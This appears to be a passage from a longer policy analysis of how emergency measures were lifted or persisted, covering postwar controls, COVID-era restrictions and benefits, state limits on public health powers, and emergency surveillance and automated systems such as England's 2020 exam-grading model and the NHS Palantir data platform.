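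The Conservatives campaigned against controls and won in 1951, though with fewer votes than Labour. Labour had already ended some food rationing, and the Conservatives took almost three years to end the rest. Britain had to import much of its food and was short of dollars to pay for it, so the pace of decontrol depended largely on supply. When Labour ended sweet rationing in April 1949, demand overwhelmed the shops, and the government had to restore rationing that August. Sweet rationing finally ended in February 1953. Public opinion probably helped elect a government that was keener on decontrol, but an election could not relieve the shortages.

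### What stayed

American rent control outlasted the general controls. New York had passed a law in March 1946 to continue OPA's rent ceilings, and Governor Thomas Dewey invoked it as soon as the federal ceilings lapsed. Elsewhere some landlords raised rents immediately, and OPA's Des Moines office received complaints of 35 per cent increases. Congress extended federal rent control in 1947 through a separate law.

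Landlords may also have had less power than meatpackers to force an end to controls by withholding supply. A landlord who keeps a flat empty loses rent every month, so the holding cost h is much higher than for a rancher, who still has the steer after waiting, and it may be heavier. Millions of tenants would also have noticed a rent increase immediately.

Some of the other measures also had lasting effects. The law that returned the railways gave federal regulators more power over rates and mergers than they had before the war. Britain stopped requiring identity cards but kept the register behind them, which the National Health Service used for its own records. Employers in the United States still withhold income tax from wages, a system Congress adopted in 1943 to help pay for the war. The resolution that repealed the Sedition Act restored the original wording of the Espionage Act of 1917,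 which is still in force.

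## What ended pandemic measures, and did the reaction go further than the expansion?

Most governments had dropped their pandemic restrictions by the end of 2022. Many American state legislatures went further and cut emergency powers that governors and health officials had held long before COVID-19. Expanded benefits mostly ended without any visible public reaction against them.

| Measure | Began | Ended | Reversal lag | How it formally ended |
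|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded US child tax credit | March 2021 | December 2021 | 9 months | The law expired |
| Domestic restrictions in England | March 2020 | February 2022 | 1 year 11 months | Government decision |
| Most of China's zero-COVID controls | January 2020 | December 2022 | 2 years 10 months | Government decision |
| Continuous Medicaid coverage in the US | March 2020 | March 2023 | 3 years | Congress set an end date |
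| US public health emergency | January 2020 | May 2023 | 3 years 3 months | The administration stopped renewing it |

### Fear and the willingness to give up rights

When the pandemic began, most people in most countries said they would give up some freedom to fight it. Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, collected 534,657 survey responses in 13 countries between March 2020 and January 2021, and questioned another 13,352 people in seven countries in more depth in spring 2020. At the start, 77 per cent of people were willing to sacrifice civil liberties, ranging from 42 per cent in Japan to 83 per cent in China.

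People were more willing to give up rights and suspend democratic procedures when they were more worried about their health. To test whether worry was the cause, the researchers used weekly changes in local deaths, which affect how worried people are, and controlled for how strict local policy was. A one-standard-deviation rise in worry, enough to move an average person past about a third of the population, increased willingness to give up one's own rights by 10.5 percentage points and willingness to suspend democratic procedures by 22.9 points.

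An experiment gave similar results. Half the participants outside China saw an explanation of how quickly the virus could spread and overwhelm hospitals. When this explanation caused the same increase in worry, willingness to give up one's own rights rose by 16 points. There was no clear effect on willingness to accept limits on movement, which is odd because those were among the main restrictions of the time.

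Public opinion on pandemic measures could change within days. In *The fragility of democratic freedoms in the Covid-19 pandemic*, Vasilopoulos, McAvay and colleagues surveyed the same people repeatedly in several European countries. In France, 66 per cent opposed tracking infected people through their phones on 16 and 17 March 2020. Opposition fell to 46 per cent a week later and to 38 per cent three weeks after that. Frightened people who strongly distrusted the government accepted phone surveillance and army-enforced curfews as readily as those who trusted it most.

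The willingness to sacrifice rights then declined. By mid-June 2020 it had fallen by as much as a fifth of a standard deviation as cases and worry fell. This looks like a thermostatic reaction to lockdowns, but it may not be one. Alsan and colleagues describe each person's choice with a simple rule, in which r is the risk a person perceives and c is the level of risk at which that person would give up a particular freedom:

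Accept the restriction if r > c

Support falls if r falls, because the danger seems to have passed, or if c rises, because people have become less tolerant of restrictions. The researchers did not try to separate these two causes. They found that the link between worry and willingness stayed roughly constant for ten months, which is consistent with people relaxing because they were less afraid. But everyone's c could have risen together without changing that link.

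Australia offers a better test, because some of its states locked down for much longer than others. Surveys in 2018, 2021, 2022 and 2023 asked whether eleven tasks, such as providing affordable housing, should be the government's responsibility. Average support fell from 7.8 to 7.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. After the lockdowns of late 2021, it fell slightly more in the places that had locked down than elsewhere, by a tiny 0.09 points or so. Those places had also started with more support for government, so some of the extra fall may be convergence, and it was not statistically significant among people who answered all four surveys.

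The Australian respondents said what government should do, so their answers come closer to measuring the preferred level, P*, than the relative preference, R. If the result is right, long lockdowns made people want slightly less government even in areas unrelated to the virus.

### Lifting the restrictions

Public opinion probably hastened the end of some mask rules. In November 2021 New Jersey's Democratic governor, Phil Murphy, won re-election by about three points, much closer than most people had expected. His advisers then reportedly held focus groups and found voters weary of restrictions. On 7 February 2022 Murphy announced that the state would stop requiring masks in schools the following month, and Democratic governors in Connecticut, Delaware and Oregon announced similar changes the same day. This looks like adaptation to public opinion, but it is hard to say how much the election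 mattered because infections from the Omicron variant were also falling steeply.

Courts ended other restrictions regardless of what most people wanted. Wisconsin's supreme court struck down the state's stay-at-home order in May 2020, and that November the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits on attendance at religious services. *Reclaiming Public Health Authority* (2024) describes some courts and legislatures limiting officials' powers amid a backlash to the orders. But a single plaintiff with a good argument can win in court even without broad public support.

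### Cutting powers older than the pandemic

When officials lift restrictions, the law that allowed them usually stays in force, and officials can use it again. From early 2021, state legislatures sought to change these laws.

Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024), which summarises research by the law professor Michelle Mello and colleagues, reports that all but 17 of the 191 laws on public health authority that states adopted from January 2021 to May 2022 imposed constraints. That probably overstates how many did. The Center for Public Health Law Research classed the 17 as expanding emergency authority. But according to *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* (2024), the researchers who tracked the rest began separating laws that limited a particular measure from laws that supported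 it only with those passed after May 2022.

The more telling figure is how many of the limits will outlast COVID-19. Mello and colleagues found 65 laws of this kind, which 24 states adopted between January 2021 and April 2023. Some of them remove whole options in any future emergency:

| New limit on officials | States |
|---|---|
| Cannot require vaccination or proof of it | 4 |
| Cannot require masks | 5 |
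| Less power to close businesses | 7 |
| Less power to restrict religious gatherings | 11 |

Other laws changed who controls emergency orders. Moran-McCabe and Baumle (2022), in *Sentinel Surveillance of Emerging Laws Limiting Public Health Emergency Orders*, counted 21 states that had limited the authority of governors or state health officials by May 2022. Fourteen of them had limited governors, state health officials and local health officials alike. Utah capped how long emergency orders could last and let its legislature end them. Kansas let counties adopt weaker rules than the governor's.

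These laws went well beyond undoing what the pandemic had added. Moran-McCabe and Baumle point out that American public health law has included strong emergency powers for centuries. Michigan's governor had relied on a 1945 statute, which the state's supreme court struck down in October 2020. The legislature repealed it the following July after opponents collected several hundred thousand signatures.

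A count of the new laws may overstate how far the cuts went. Mello and colleagues note that most of the old laws did not clearly allow officials to restrict large groups of people for long periods, because legislators had written them for short, local emergencies. Some of the new limits therefore removed powers that officials had claimed but did not clearly hold. Some were also sensible, such as requiring officials to explain their orders, yet a count gives these the same weight as a ban on mask mandates.

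Overshoot can mean that a government ends up with less power than it had before the crisis, or with less than the public wants. Suppose emergency powers rose from 100 to 140 during the pandemic, and the experience lowered the public's preferred level from 100 to 90. If powers then fall to 90, they are below where they started, but the public has what it wants. If they fall to 70, they have overshot in both senses, and the thermostatic model predicts that the public will want more. The state laws are good evidence that powers fell below their pre-pandemic level. Without surveys of how much emergency power people want, nobody can say how many of the laws also cut powers below the public's preferred level.

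### Public reaction or party politics?

Journalists at the time attributed these laws to public anger. A Kaiser Health News investigation, summarised in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *More than half of states have rolled back public health powers* (2021), found that at least 26 states had permanently weakened public health authority by September 2021. It described Republican legislators as spurred on by voters angry about lockdowns and mask mandates.

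*Factors limiting US public health emergency authority during COVID‐19* (Zhang, Warner and Meredith, 2023) compared all 50 states and attributed limits on emergency authority mainly to politicisation and to competition between governors and legislatures, rather than to pushback against the public health response. States where Republicans controlled the whole government were more likely to pass limits in 2021 and 2022, and states with more professional legislatures were less likely to.

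This is a serious problem for a simple thermostatic explanation, in which people react to the policy they live under, but less of a problem if they react to what they see in the national news. A voter in a state with few restrictions could watch reports of closed schools in California and want to prevent the same thing at home. Party control also partly reflects public opinion, since Republican legislators answer mainly to Republican voters, who had turned against the restrictions more than other people had. Zhang and colleagues did not include public opinion among the five state characteristics they examined, so their results can't rule out its influence.

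Competition between the branches would have produced some of these laws anyway. Governors had ruled by decree for months, and legislators of either party might have wanted their influence back.

Voters were divided over giving legislatures more power relative to governors. In May 2021 Pennsylvanians narrowly approved constitutional amendments that cut the length of a governor's emergency declaration from 90 days to 21, unless the legislature extends it. The state's Republican legislature had proposed the change while a Democrat was governor. In November 2022 Kentucky's voters rejected an amendment that would have let their legislature call itself into session, which supporters wanted partly because of disputes over the pandemic.

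The most likely explanation is that the pandemic gave Republican legislators a grievance and an audience for it. *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority* attributes the pressure to a vocal minority and well-organised national campaigns, which is closer to Patashnik's account of countermobilisation than to the thermostatic model. Its publishers campaign for stronger public health powers, so they have a reason to see their opponents as few, but the evidence from the states supports their account.

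### Vaccine requirements since 2023

After the first wave of laws, legislators kept proposing limits but passed fewer of them. States enacted 42 laws on public health authority between May 2022 and October 2023, according to *Recent State Legislative Attempts to Restructure Public Health Authority*. In the first months of 2023, legislators introduced 196 bills about school vaccine requirements and who may give vaccines. Only 11 became law, and eight of those let more kinds of health workers give vaccines. The article concluded that the trend toward limits had already reversed.

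That was premature, at least for what legislators wanted. In the year to July 2026, states considered 84 bills to reduce vaccine requirements or widen exemptions and 18 to do the opposite, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *2025/2026 State Legislative Sessions* (2026). Seventeen bills would have banned all vaccine mandates. Only two bills on requirements or exemptions became law, and both made small changes, such as letting nurse practitioners sign exemption forms. Arizona's legislature passed a broad ban on vaccine and mask requirements, but the governor vetoed it. Idaho had gone further a year earlier, when it barred most businesses and public bodies from requiring medical treatment, including vaccines.

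States also continued to limit officials' general powers, though on a smaller scale. ASTHO, the association of state and territorial health officials, reports that at least eight states considered bills on public health authority in 2025 and that several jurisdictions removed or limited it. In 2026 Nebraska began requiring local health commissioners to get approval from elected representatives before taking certain measures, including distributing vaccines.

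Meanwhile, some states began to react against federal vaccine policy. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member of the committee that advises the federal government on vaccines, and in December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns. In the following session, the Association of Immunization Managers counted 36 bills to loosen the link between state law and the committee's advice, up from almost none the year before. It listed 14 measures responding to federal policy as enacted. The states involved were mostly Democratic, and they were trying to protect existing policy from a federal retreat. This was the same kind of reaction as the laws of 2021 but in the opposite direction, and party lines shaped it just as much.

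Florida shows how a reaction to pandemic rules can spread to much older ones. In August 2026 the state's health department proposed to stop requiring four vaccines for school: hepatitis B, chickenpox, Hib (which protects against a form of meningitis) and pneumococcal (Sheridan, 2026, *Florida seeks to repeal four vaccines from school entry requirements*). The department chose these because the newer requirements, from the 1980s and 1990s, rest on its own rules. The legislature wrote most school vaccines into statute, which is harder to change (Sheridan, 2026, *What are the 4 vaccines Florida wants to make optional*).

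Opponents then challenged the proposal. In late October, a judge agreed to speed up the hearing, so the change could still take effect before Governor Ron DeSantis leaves office on 5 January (Sexton, 2026, *‘Ambitious’ timeline means DeSantis could pass new vax rules*). The case was still open on 9 November, when *Number of plaintiffs in vaccine rule challenge grows by two* (Sexton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to limit the number of challengers.

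National polls by the Pew Research Center directly measured P*, the preferred level, for school vaccines. The share of Americans who thought public schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for healthy children fell from 82 per cent in 2019 to 70 per cent in 2023. The drop was almost entirely among Republicans, and a large majority still wanted the requirement. The polls covered the whole country and asked about a different vaccine from Florida's four, but they suggest that a state that ended its school requirements altogether would have overshot in both senses, leaving it with less power than before the pandemic and less than most people want.

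### Benefits that ran out

The American Rescue Plan, which President Biden signed in March 2021, raised the child tax credit from $2,000 a child to $3,000, or $3,600 for children under six. It also gave the full amount to families too poor to owe income tax. From July the government paid half of the credit in monthly instalments. Congress limited the increase to one year to hold down the law's cost.

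The House passed a one-year extension of the expanded child tax credit in November 2021. Democrats held 50 of the 100 Senate seats and no Republican supported the bill, so they needed all their own members and the vice president's tie-breaking vote. On 19 December Senator Joe Manchin of West Virginia said he would not vote for it, citing inflation and the national debt. The payments had stopped four days earlier. The child poverty rate rose from 5.2 per cent in 2021 to 12.4 per cent in 2022 by the Census Bureau's broader measure, which counts tax credits. The end of other pandemic aid also contributed to the rise.

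The expanded child tax credit ended because it had an expiry date and its Senate supporters were one vote short of extending it. A permanent credit would have survived with the same 49 supporters and a president on their side. Public opinion may have influenced Joe Manchin, who withheld the missing vote, since his state, West Virginia, had voted for Donald Trump by 39 points. But many families there were receiving the money.

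The episode also counts against Patashnik's suggestion that temporary benefits can create their own defenders. Tens of millions of families received the credit, but after six payments they had not organised to keep it. They may have needed more time, or they may have seen the money as another emergency cheque.

The pandemic expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, ended more slowly. In March 2020 Congress gave states extra money on condition that they did not remove anyone from Medicaid during the public health emergency. Enrolment in Medicaid and the related programme for children rose from about 71 million to about 94 million. The condition had no fixed end date and lasted as long as the administration kept renewing the emergency. Hodge (2023) notes in *Out Like a Lion* that members of Congress had been urging the administration to end the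 emergency since mid-2021.

In December 2022, Congress passed a budget law that let states start removing people from Medicaid in April 2023, a month before the administration ended the emergency. Ending the guarantee of continuous coverage saved the federal government money, and Congress spent some of the savings on other health programmes. States then removed more than 25 million people, most of them for paperwork reasons and not because officials had found them ineligible. Public demand seems to have played little part, since Congress made the change as part of a bargain over a very large bill, and many of the people affected learned of it only when their coverage stopped.

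One benefit ended because its supporters were a vote short, and the other because its supporters found a better use for the money. Neither case fits a model in which the public asks for less and politicians comply.

### China's exit from zero-COVID

China's leaders do not face competitive elections, but they can still fear unrest. Under the zero-COVID policy, the government tried to stop every outbreak with mass testing, quarantine and lockdowns. In surveys by Alsan and colleagues in spring 2020, Chinese respondents had been the most willing to give up rights, but by late 2022 many had endured repeated lockdowns.

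On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats in Urumqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had delayed the rescue, which officials denied. Protests spread within days to Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. On 7 December the government ended most mass testing and let people with mild infections stay at home. On 8 January 2023 it stopped quarantining travellers from abroad.

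The timing suggests that the protests mattered, but there are other explanations:

- The government had already started to loosen the policy. On 11 November, two weeks before the fire, it had shortened quarantine and told local officials to avoid excessive restrictions.
- The virus was escaping control. Officials were reporting record numbers of cases by late November, and Omicron spread too fast for the old methods to work without even harsher lockdowns.
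- The policy had become very expensive. Local governments were paying for endless tests while the economy slowed.

These pressures explain why China would have had to leave zero-COVID eventually, but they explain less well why it left within two weeks of the protests, at the start of winter, when many of its oldest people had not had a booster. A planned exit would probably have followed a vaccination drive, so the protests may have brought the date forward, although local officials may just have given up once infections overwhelmed them. There is no reliable polling to settle the question, and China's leaders have not published their deliberations.

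China's rapid exit from zero-COVID was deadly. Outside estimates put the deaths in the wave that followed at between one and two million, far above the official count. China kept the policy too long and then dropped it before the country was ready. Any government that ignores discontent until it is forced to respond runs the same risk.

### What stayed

Some pandemic changes have lasted. Before 2020 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, paid for few remote consultations, and generally only for rural patients who had travelled to a clinic for them. In March 2020 the government let patients across the country use them from home. Congress made this permanent for mental health care and has repeatedly extended it for other kinds of care. The temporary rules lapsed for about six weeks during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, and Congress then restored them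 retroactively.

States have also kept expanding who may give vaccines, even as some restricted vaccine mandates. The eight expansion laws of early 2023 covered pharmacists, pharmacy technicians, dentists and others, and the Republican states of Kansas, Montana and West Virginia passed some of them.

Both changes give people an option that nobody has to use. Patients who dislike video calls can still visit a doctor, so few people have a reason to organise against the changes. Both also have permanent defenders in the clinics and pharmacies that earn money from them. The child tax credit did not force anyone to do anything either, and it benefited far more people, but it cost over $100 billion a year and had no industry to defend it.

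## Has backlash removed surveillance and automated decisions adopted in emergencies?

Public reaction has ended some emergency surveillance and automation within days, but other systems ran for more than a decade or are still in use. These systems are the closest precedents for delegating to AI, because governments had software do work that people used to do or that nobody could have done by hand.

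### Exam grades in England

On 18 March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams to slow the spread of COVID-19. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the replacement, which was meant to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved. Teachers tend to predict grades generously, so Ofqual designed a model to keep results in line with earlier years.

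For most A level classes it worked like this:

1. The school gave every student a grade in each subject and ranked the students from strongest to weakest.
2. The exam board looked up what share of the school's students had got each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
3. It adjusted those shares if this year's students had done better or worse than their predecessors in GCSEs, the exams students take at 16.
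4. It went down the school's ranking, giving out each grade until that grade's share ran out.

The third step used this formula:

Share of students at a grade = C + r × (q − p)

C is the school's past share at that grade. Based on national data, q is the share expected from this year's students' GCSE results, and p is the share that would have been expected from past students. The proportion of this year's students with GCSE results on record is r.

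Suppose 10 per cent of a school's chemistry students used to get an A*, the top grade, and that q is 12 per cent, p is 9 per cent and r is 0.8. The new share is 10 + 0.8 × 3, or 12.4 per cent, which is about three students in a class of 25. If the teachers had awarded six A* grades, the students ranked fourth to sixth would drop to an A or lower, however good their work was. In a class of that size, the teachers' ranking affected the results but their grades did not.

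Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, and classes of up to about 15 got a mixture of the two methods. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools. Critics concluded that the model favoured the rich, but Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the adjustments were similar in size across social groups. The gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at the top two grades, and larger for worse-off students at lower grades.

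The process lowered roughly 39 per cent of A level grades, nearly all by only one grade, but some students lost university places. In the days after the results on 13 August, students protested outside the education department and in Parliament Square, and campaigners prepared legal challenges. Williamson told The Times there would be "no U-turn, no change". Two days later, on 17 August, he reversed his position. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) records that students received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated grade.

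Few reversals meet the attribution test so well, because the minister had just refused to change course, no court had ruled, and the pandemic was not over. However, English ministers had already seen a similar government back down, which complicates the attribution. All four UK nations had combined teachers' grades, rankings and past results in some way, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, and Scotland had dropped its adjustments on 11 August after a week of protest.

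### Total Information Awareness

In January 2002, DARPA set up an office for Total Information Awareness, its programme to search records for signs of terrorist plots. The system was still a research project, and DARPA said much of the testing used invented data.

The programme attracted little attention until November 2002, when the New York Times described it and the columnist William Safire attacked it. Its director, John Poindexter, was easy to criticise because he had been national security adviser during the Iran–Contra affair and a jury had convicted him of lying to Congress, though an appeals court had overturned the verdict. In February 2003 Congress restricted the programme's funding and required a report on it. That May, DARPA changed its name from Total Information Awareness to Terrorism Information Awareness. In July, senators revealed that the same office was planning a market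 in which traders could bet on political events in the Middle East, possibly including assassinations. Poindexter resigned, and Congress closed the office in September.

Shane Harris reported in *TIA Lives On* (2006) that two of the main projects that had moved to intelligence agencies were with a research group at National Security Agency (NSA) headquarters, under new names.

### Telephone records

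The NSA began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk in October 2001, on President Bush's authority. From May 2006, a secret court approved the collection under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said.

An analyst who suspected a number could look up everyone it had been in contact with, then their contacts, then the contacts of those people. If each person had 75 contacts and none overlapped, the three steps would reach:

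75 + 75² + 75³ = 427,575 people

In January 2014, seven months after the NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists proof of the programme, President Obama limited searches to two steps. On the same assumptions, a two-step search reaches 5,700 people, nearly 99 per cent fewer than before. Obama made the change without a vote in Congress, but the NSA went on collecting the records.

Disclosure alone had not ended the programme. USA Today had reported the database in May 2006, but the government did not confirm it, and in a Washington Post–ABC News poll taken the night of the report, 63 per cent of respondents found it an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. In 2013 Snowden's documents made the programme impossible to deny. Approval of the collection in Pew Research Center polls fell from 50 per cent in July 2013 to 40 per cent the following January.

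Pew also asked whether anti-terrorism policy had gone too far in restricting civil liberties or not far enough in protecting the country, a question close to relative preference, R. In July 2013, 47 per cent said too far and 35 per cent said not far enough. By September 2014, after Islamic State had seized much of northern Iraq, 35 per cent said too far and 50 per cent said not far enough. Before Congress had done anything, the threat had made people want more protection.

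Congress still acted after the general mood had changed, largely because of a deadline. The backlash of 2013 had put reform on the agenda, but a bill failed in the Senate in November 2014, two votes short of the 60 it needed. A sunset clause then forced a decision, because section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015. In May, a federal appeals court also ruled that the section had never authorised bulk collection. The USA FREEDOM Act became law on 2 June, and bulk collection stopped that November, 14 years after it began.

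Under the replacement programme, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those linked to particular suspects. But the NSA still received 534 million call records in 2017, when it had 40 targets, according to the intelligence agencies' transparency report. In 2018 the agency deleted years of records because it had received some it had no right to, and it then shut the programme down. Congress let the legal authority lapse in March 2020. The programme ended mostly because it was expensive and produced little, and its end drew little public attention. In 2018 and 2024, Congress renewed a separate power to collect foreigners' communications, which also picks up Americans' messages.

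### Facial recognition at the tax agency

During the pandemic, American states lost many billions of dollars in unemployment benefits to fraud. More than two dozen states hired ID.me, a private company, to check claimants' identities. A claimant photographed an identity document and took a selfie, and software compared the two faces. People whose check failed had to wait for a video interview. Two House committees later found that these waits averaged more than four hours in 14 states.

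In November 2021 the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced that taxpayers would need to use the company ID.me to access their online accounts from summer 2022. Few people noticed until the security journalist Brian Krebs described the process on 19 January 2022. A week later ID.me's chief executive admitted that the company also compared new selfies with a database of other faces to catch repeat fraudsters, after earlier suggesting that it did not. Members of both parties objected, and on 7 February the IRS said it would move away from facial recognition.

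The IRS retreated only partly. Two weeks later it let people prove their identity in a video interview, but it kept ID.me and left the selfie as an option. Many state unemployment agencies, including California's, also kept ID.me.

### Contact-tracing apps

Most contact-tracing apps ended quietly after they stopped being useful. Australia's COVIDSafe, which cost more than A$21 million, found only 17 close contacts that human tracers had missed. The government shut it down in August 2022, and a law passed in the app's first weeks required officials to delete the data.

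Norway's first contact-tracing app, launched in April 2020, recorded users' locations and stored them centrally. In June, the data protection authority gave notice that it would ban the app because infections were too few to justify the intrusion. The public health institute stopped collecting data three days later and deleted what it had, then introduced a less intrusive app that December.

People in England and Wales could stop using the NHS COVID-19 app without waiting for a repeal, because it was voluntary. In one week of July 2021, nearly 700,000 people received alerts to isolate, and many users deleted the app or switched off its alerts. The government made the app less sensitive within weeks and closed it in April 2023.

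Backlash can also limit how data is used without ending its use. Singapore had promised to use its contact-tracing data only to fight COVID-19, but in January 2021 a minister disclosed that the police could obtain it. After an outcry, parliament allowed police to access the data only when investigating serious crimes.

### The NHS data platform

The English health service's data platform has lasted longer than officials said it would. In *The power of data in a pandemic* (2020), they announced a store of COVID-19 data that would show, for example, how many hospital beds were free. Palantir, an American data analytics company, supplied Foundry, the software that combined the data. The officials said they would use the data only for COVID-19 and close the store once they had contained the outbreak.

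Palantir charged £1 at first, according to Digital Health's *Palantir’s road to the Federated Data Platform contract* (2023), but by December 2020 it had a two-year contract worth £23.5 million. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the company's talks with health service leaders had started about 18 months before that deal, so the emergency sped up an existing relationship. Officials had promised openness, but Understanding Patient Data complained in *Data in the time of Covid 19* (2020) that officials published the contracts only under threat of legal action.

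Health bodies continued to share confidential patient information after the government's emergency notices requiring them to do so expired on 30 June 2022. NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store* explains that the regulations behind the notices also allowed them to share it voluntarily. In June 2023 the NHS signed a 12-month contract to keep the pandemic products running and move them to a permanent platform. By then, the products were also being used to reduce the backlog of planned operations, according to NHS England's *Procurement*.

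In November 2023, a group of companies led by Palantir won the contract for that platform, worth up to £330 million over seven years. The Federated Data Platform links records that hospitals hold in different systems, so that staff can schedule operations or find free beds. It helps staff plan care but does not decide who gets treatment, so it is a less direct precedent for AI delegation than the exam model. In 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that 171 hospital trusts and 41 regional health boards had signed up, according to Westminster Brief's *Palantir*.

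According to Powell's *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (2026), critics dislike Palantir's other work and values, doubt the evidence of benefits, and fear lock-in, which would make it hard for the health service to change supplier. NHS England's *Contract explainer* responds that staff can export data at any time, that the service owns its data model, and that its own employees maintain many of the national products. But Palantir owns Foundry, the underlying software. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault in which customers build things with the bank's tools. He said they can take their property to another bank but have to leave some of the tools behind.

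Hennessy told the MPs that Greater Manchester's own system could match the Palantir platform for planning regional services. Places that had little in place before and built everything on Foundry were most at risk of lock-in. The health service had also lost skilled data staff to voluntary redundancy, which left it with less capacity to fall back on.

The health service's contract with Palantir ran only until March 2027 unless ministers extended it, so they could let it end without cancelling it. Two parliamentary committees wanted it to end. In *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026), one of them, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, urged the government to build a replacement or find a British supplier.

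On 16 November 2026 the health minister James Frith extended Palantir's NHS contract for two years, calling this "a bridge, not the destination". Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that the search for the next supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. If it starts in July 2027, it would finish around January 2029, about two months before the extension ends. If it starts in October or later, it would finish after the extension ends. Either way, there would be little or no time to move more than 200 organisations to a new system, so a further extension seems likely unless Palantir wins again. Frith did not say whether the company may bid.

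Writing for the campaign group Foxglove, Hegarty (2026) says in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029* that the extension looks like lock-in, and credits campaigners with preventing a routine renewal months earlier. Foxglove has an interest in both claims, but the evidence supports the one about lock-in. At the committee's hearing, even witnesses who thought British firms could build an alternative doubted they could do so by March 2027.

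However, the platform may be worth keeping, so its persistence isn't proof of failure. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told the committee that nobody could yet be sure of its benefits without an evaluation of what would have happened otherwise. The health service has commissioned one, but the final report is due in 2029, probably too late to influence the choice of the next supplier.

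### What explains the speed?

| Case | Adopted | Disclosed | Reversed | Who reversed it | Fallback | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English exam model | March to August 2020 | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Ministers and Ofqual | Teachers' grades | Calculated grades that were higher than teachers' |
| Total Information Awareness | January 2002 | November 2002 | September 2003 | Congress | None needed, as it was still research | Projects at intelligence agencies |
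| US telephone records | October 2001 | May 2006 and June 2013 | November 2015 | Congress, after a court ruling | Phone companies' own records | Narrower collection until about 2019 |
| ID.me at the IRS | November 2021 | January 2022 | February 2022 | The IRS | Video interviews | ID.me, with an optional selfie |
| Norway's first tracing app | April 2020 | At launch | June 2020 | Health institute, after the regulator's warning | Human contact tracers | A less intrusive app |
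| NHS COVID-19 app | September 2020 | At launch | April 2023 | UK government | General health advice | No active app |
| NHS data platform | March 2020 | March 2020; contracts in June | Not reversed; contract extended to 2029 | None so far | Local systems in some areas | The whole platform |

The exam model lasted four days after effective disclosure, the IRS requirement 19 days, Total Information Awareness ten months, and the bulk collection of telephone records almost two and a half years.

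One possible explanation is visible personal harm, but two cases count against it. Each student could see exactly how the model had hurt them, whereas almost nobody could tell whether the NSA had searched their records. But Total Information Awareness ended fairly quickly without a single identifiable victim. And people waiting for unemployment money suffered more from ID.me's checks than taxpayers who were asked for a selfie, yet it was the tax agency that retreated. Taxpayers are a larger and more influential group, so the number and standing of the people affected may matter more than how badly the system treats them.

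Backlash seems more likely to remove a measure when a single office is responsible for it. Williamson and the IRS could each change course with an announcement, while ending the telephone programme involved the president, the courts and both chambers of Congress. Critics of ID.me had to persuade only one tax agency, but would have had to win the same argument in dozens of states. Having a single responsible office does not guarantee removal, since British ministers could have ended Palantir's contract on their own by letting it lapse, but extended it.

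The availability of a ready substitute best explains which systems were removed. Exam boards already had teachers' grades, the IRS could offer interviews, and the phone companies had their own call records. Congress could close Total Information Awareness without a substitute because no one yet relied on it. The NHS platform is the only system in the table that survived, and the only one that thousands of staff used every day and that had no national replacement. The amount of work that would stop if officials switched a system off may matter more than whether it has a substitute.

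This pattern is only plausible, because it rests on seven cases that differ in many ways. Having a substitute also doesn't guarantee quick removal. The phone companies had the records all along, yet the telephone programme was slow to end.

### Quiet survivals

Famous reversals are much easier to find than systems that stayed in place without attracting attention, so a list of known cases will overstate how often these systems end. Suppose, hypothetically, that governments adopt 100 systems in emergencies and later withdraw 20 of them after a public row. If a researcher hears about 80 per cent of the withdrawn systems but only 10 per cent of the 80 that survive, the researcher's list will contain 16 reversals and 8 survivals. Two-thirds of the listed systems will have ended, compared with one in five of all those adopted.

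*Automating Public Services* (Redden et al., 2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in several countries had cancelled or paused. These cases help explain why systems fail, but calculating how often they are removed would also require a count of the systems still running. Lewis's study of American agencies avoided this bias by starting from a list of every agency created. Nobody has such a list for emergency software, and it would miss secret programmes anyway. The telephone programme, for example, would not be in the table if USA Today and Snowden had not disclosed it.

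The bias also affects the three explanations of speed. Visible harm and a single office to blame make a good news story, so cases with those features are more likely to become known.

### Can the backlash be mistaken?

Rolling back a security measure can itself be a mistake. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argued in *Libertarian Panics* (2005) that people can panic about security measures just as they panic about threats. Civil libertarians often say that fear distorts judgement after an attack because vivid events are easy to recall, alarm spreads from person to person, and people who already agree push each other to extremes. Vermeule accepted that these things happen but pointed out that they are not limited to fear of terrorists. A striking story about government spying can spread in the same way and convince people that a justified measure is oppressive. He suggested that the reaction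 to the PATRIOT Act might be an example.

The later history of that law counts against this suggestion. Much of the alarm in 2003 was about section 215, which critics thought would let the FBI inspect library records. The Justice Department replied that it had never used the section, which made the critics look hysterical. Three years later a secret court accepted section 215 as grounds for collecting nearly everyone's telephone records. The critics had misjudged how the government would use the power, but they were right that it was dangerously broad. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an official watchdog, found no threat to the United States where the telephone programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

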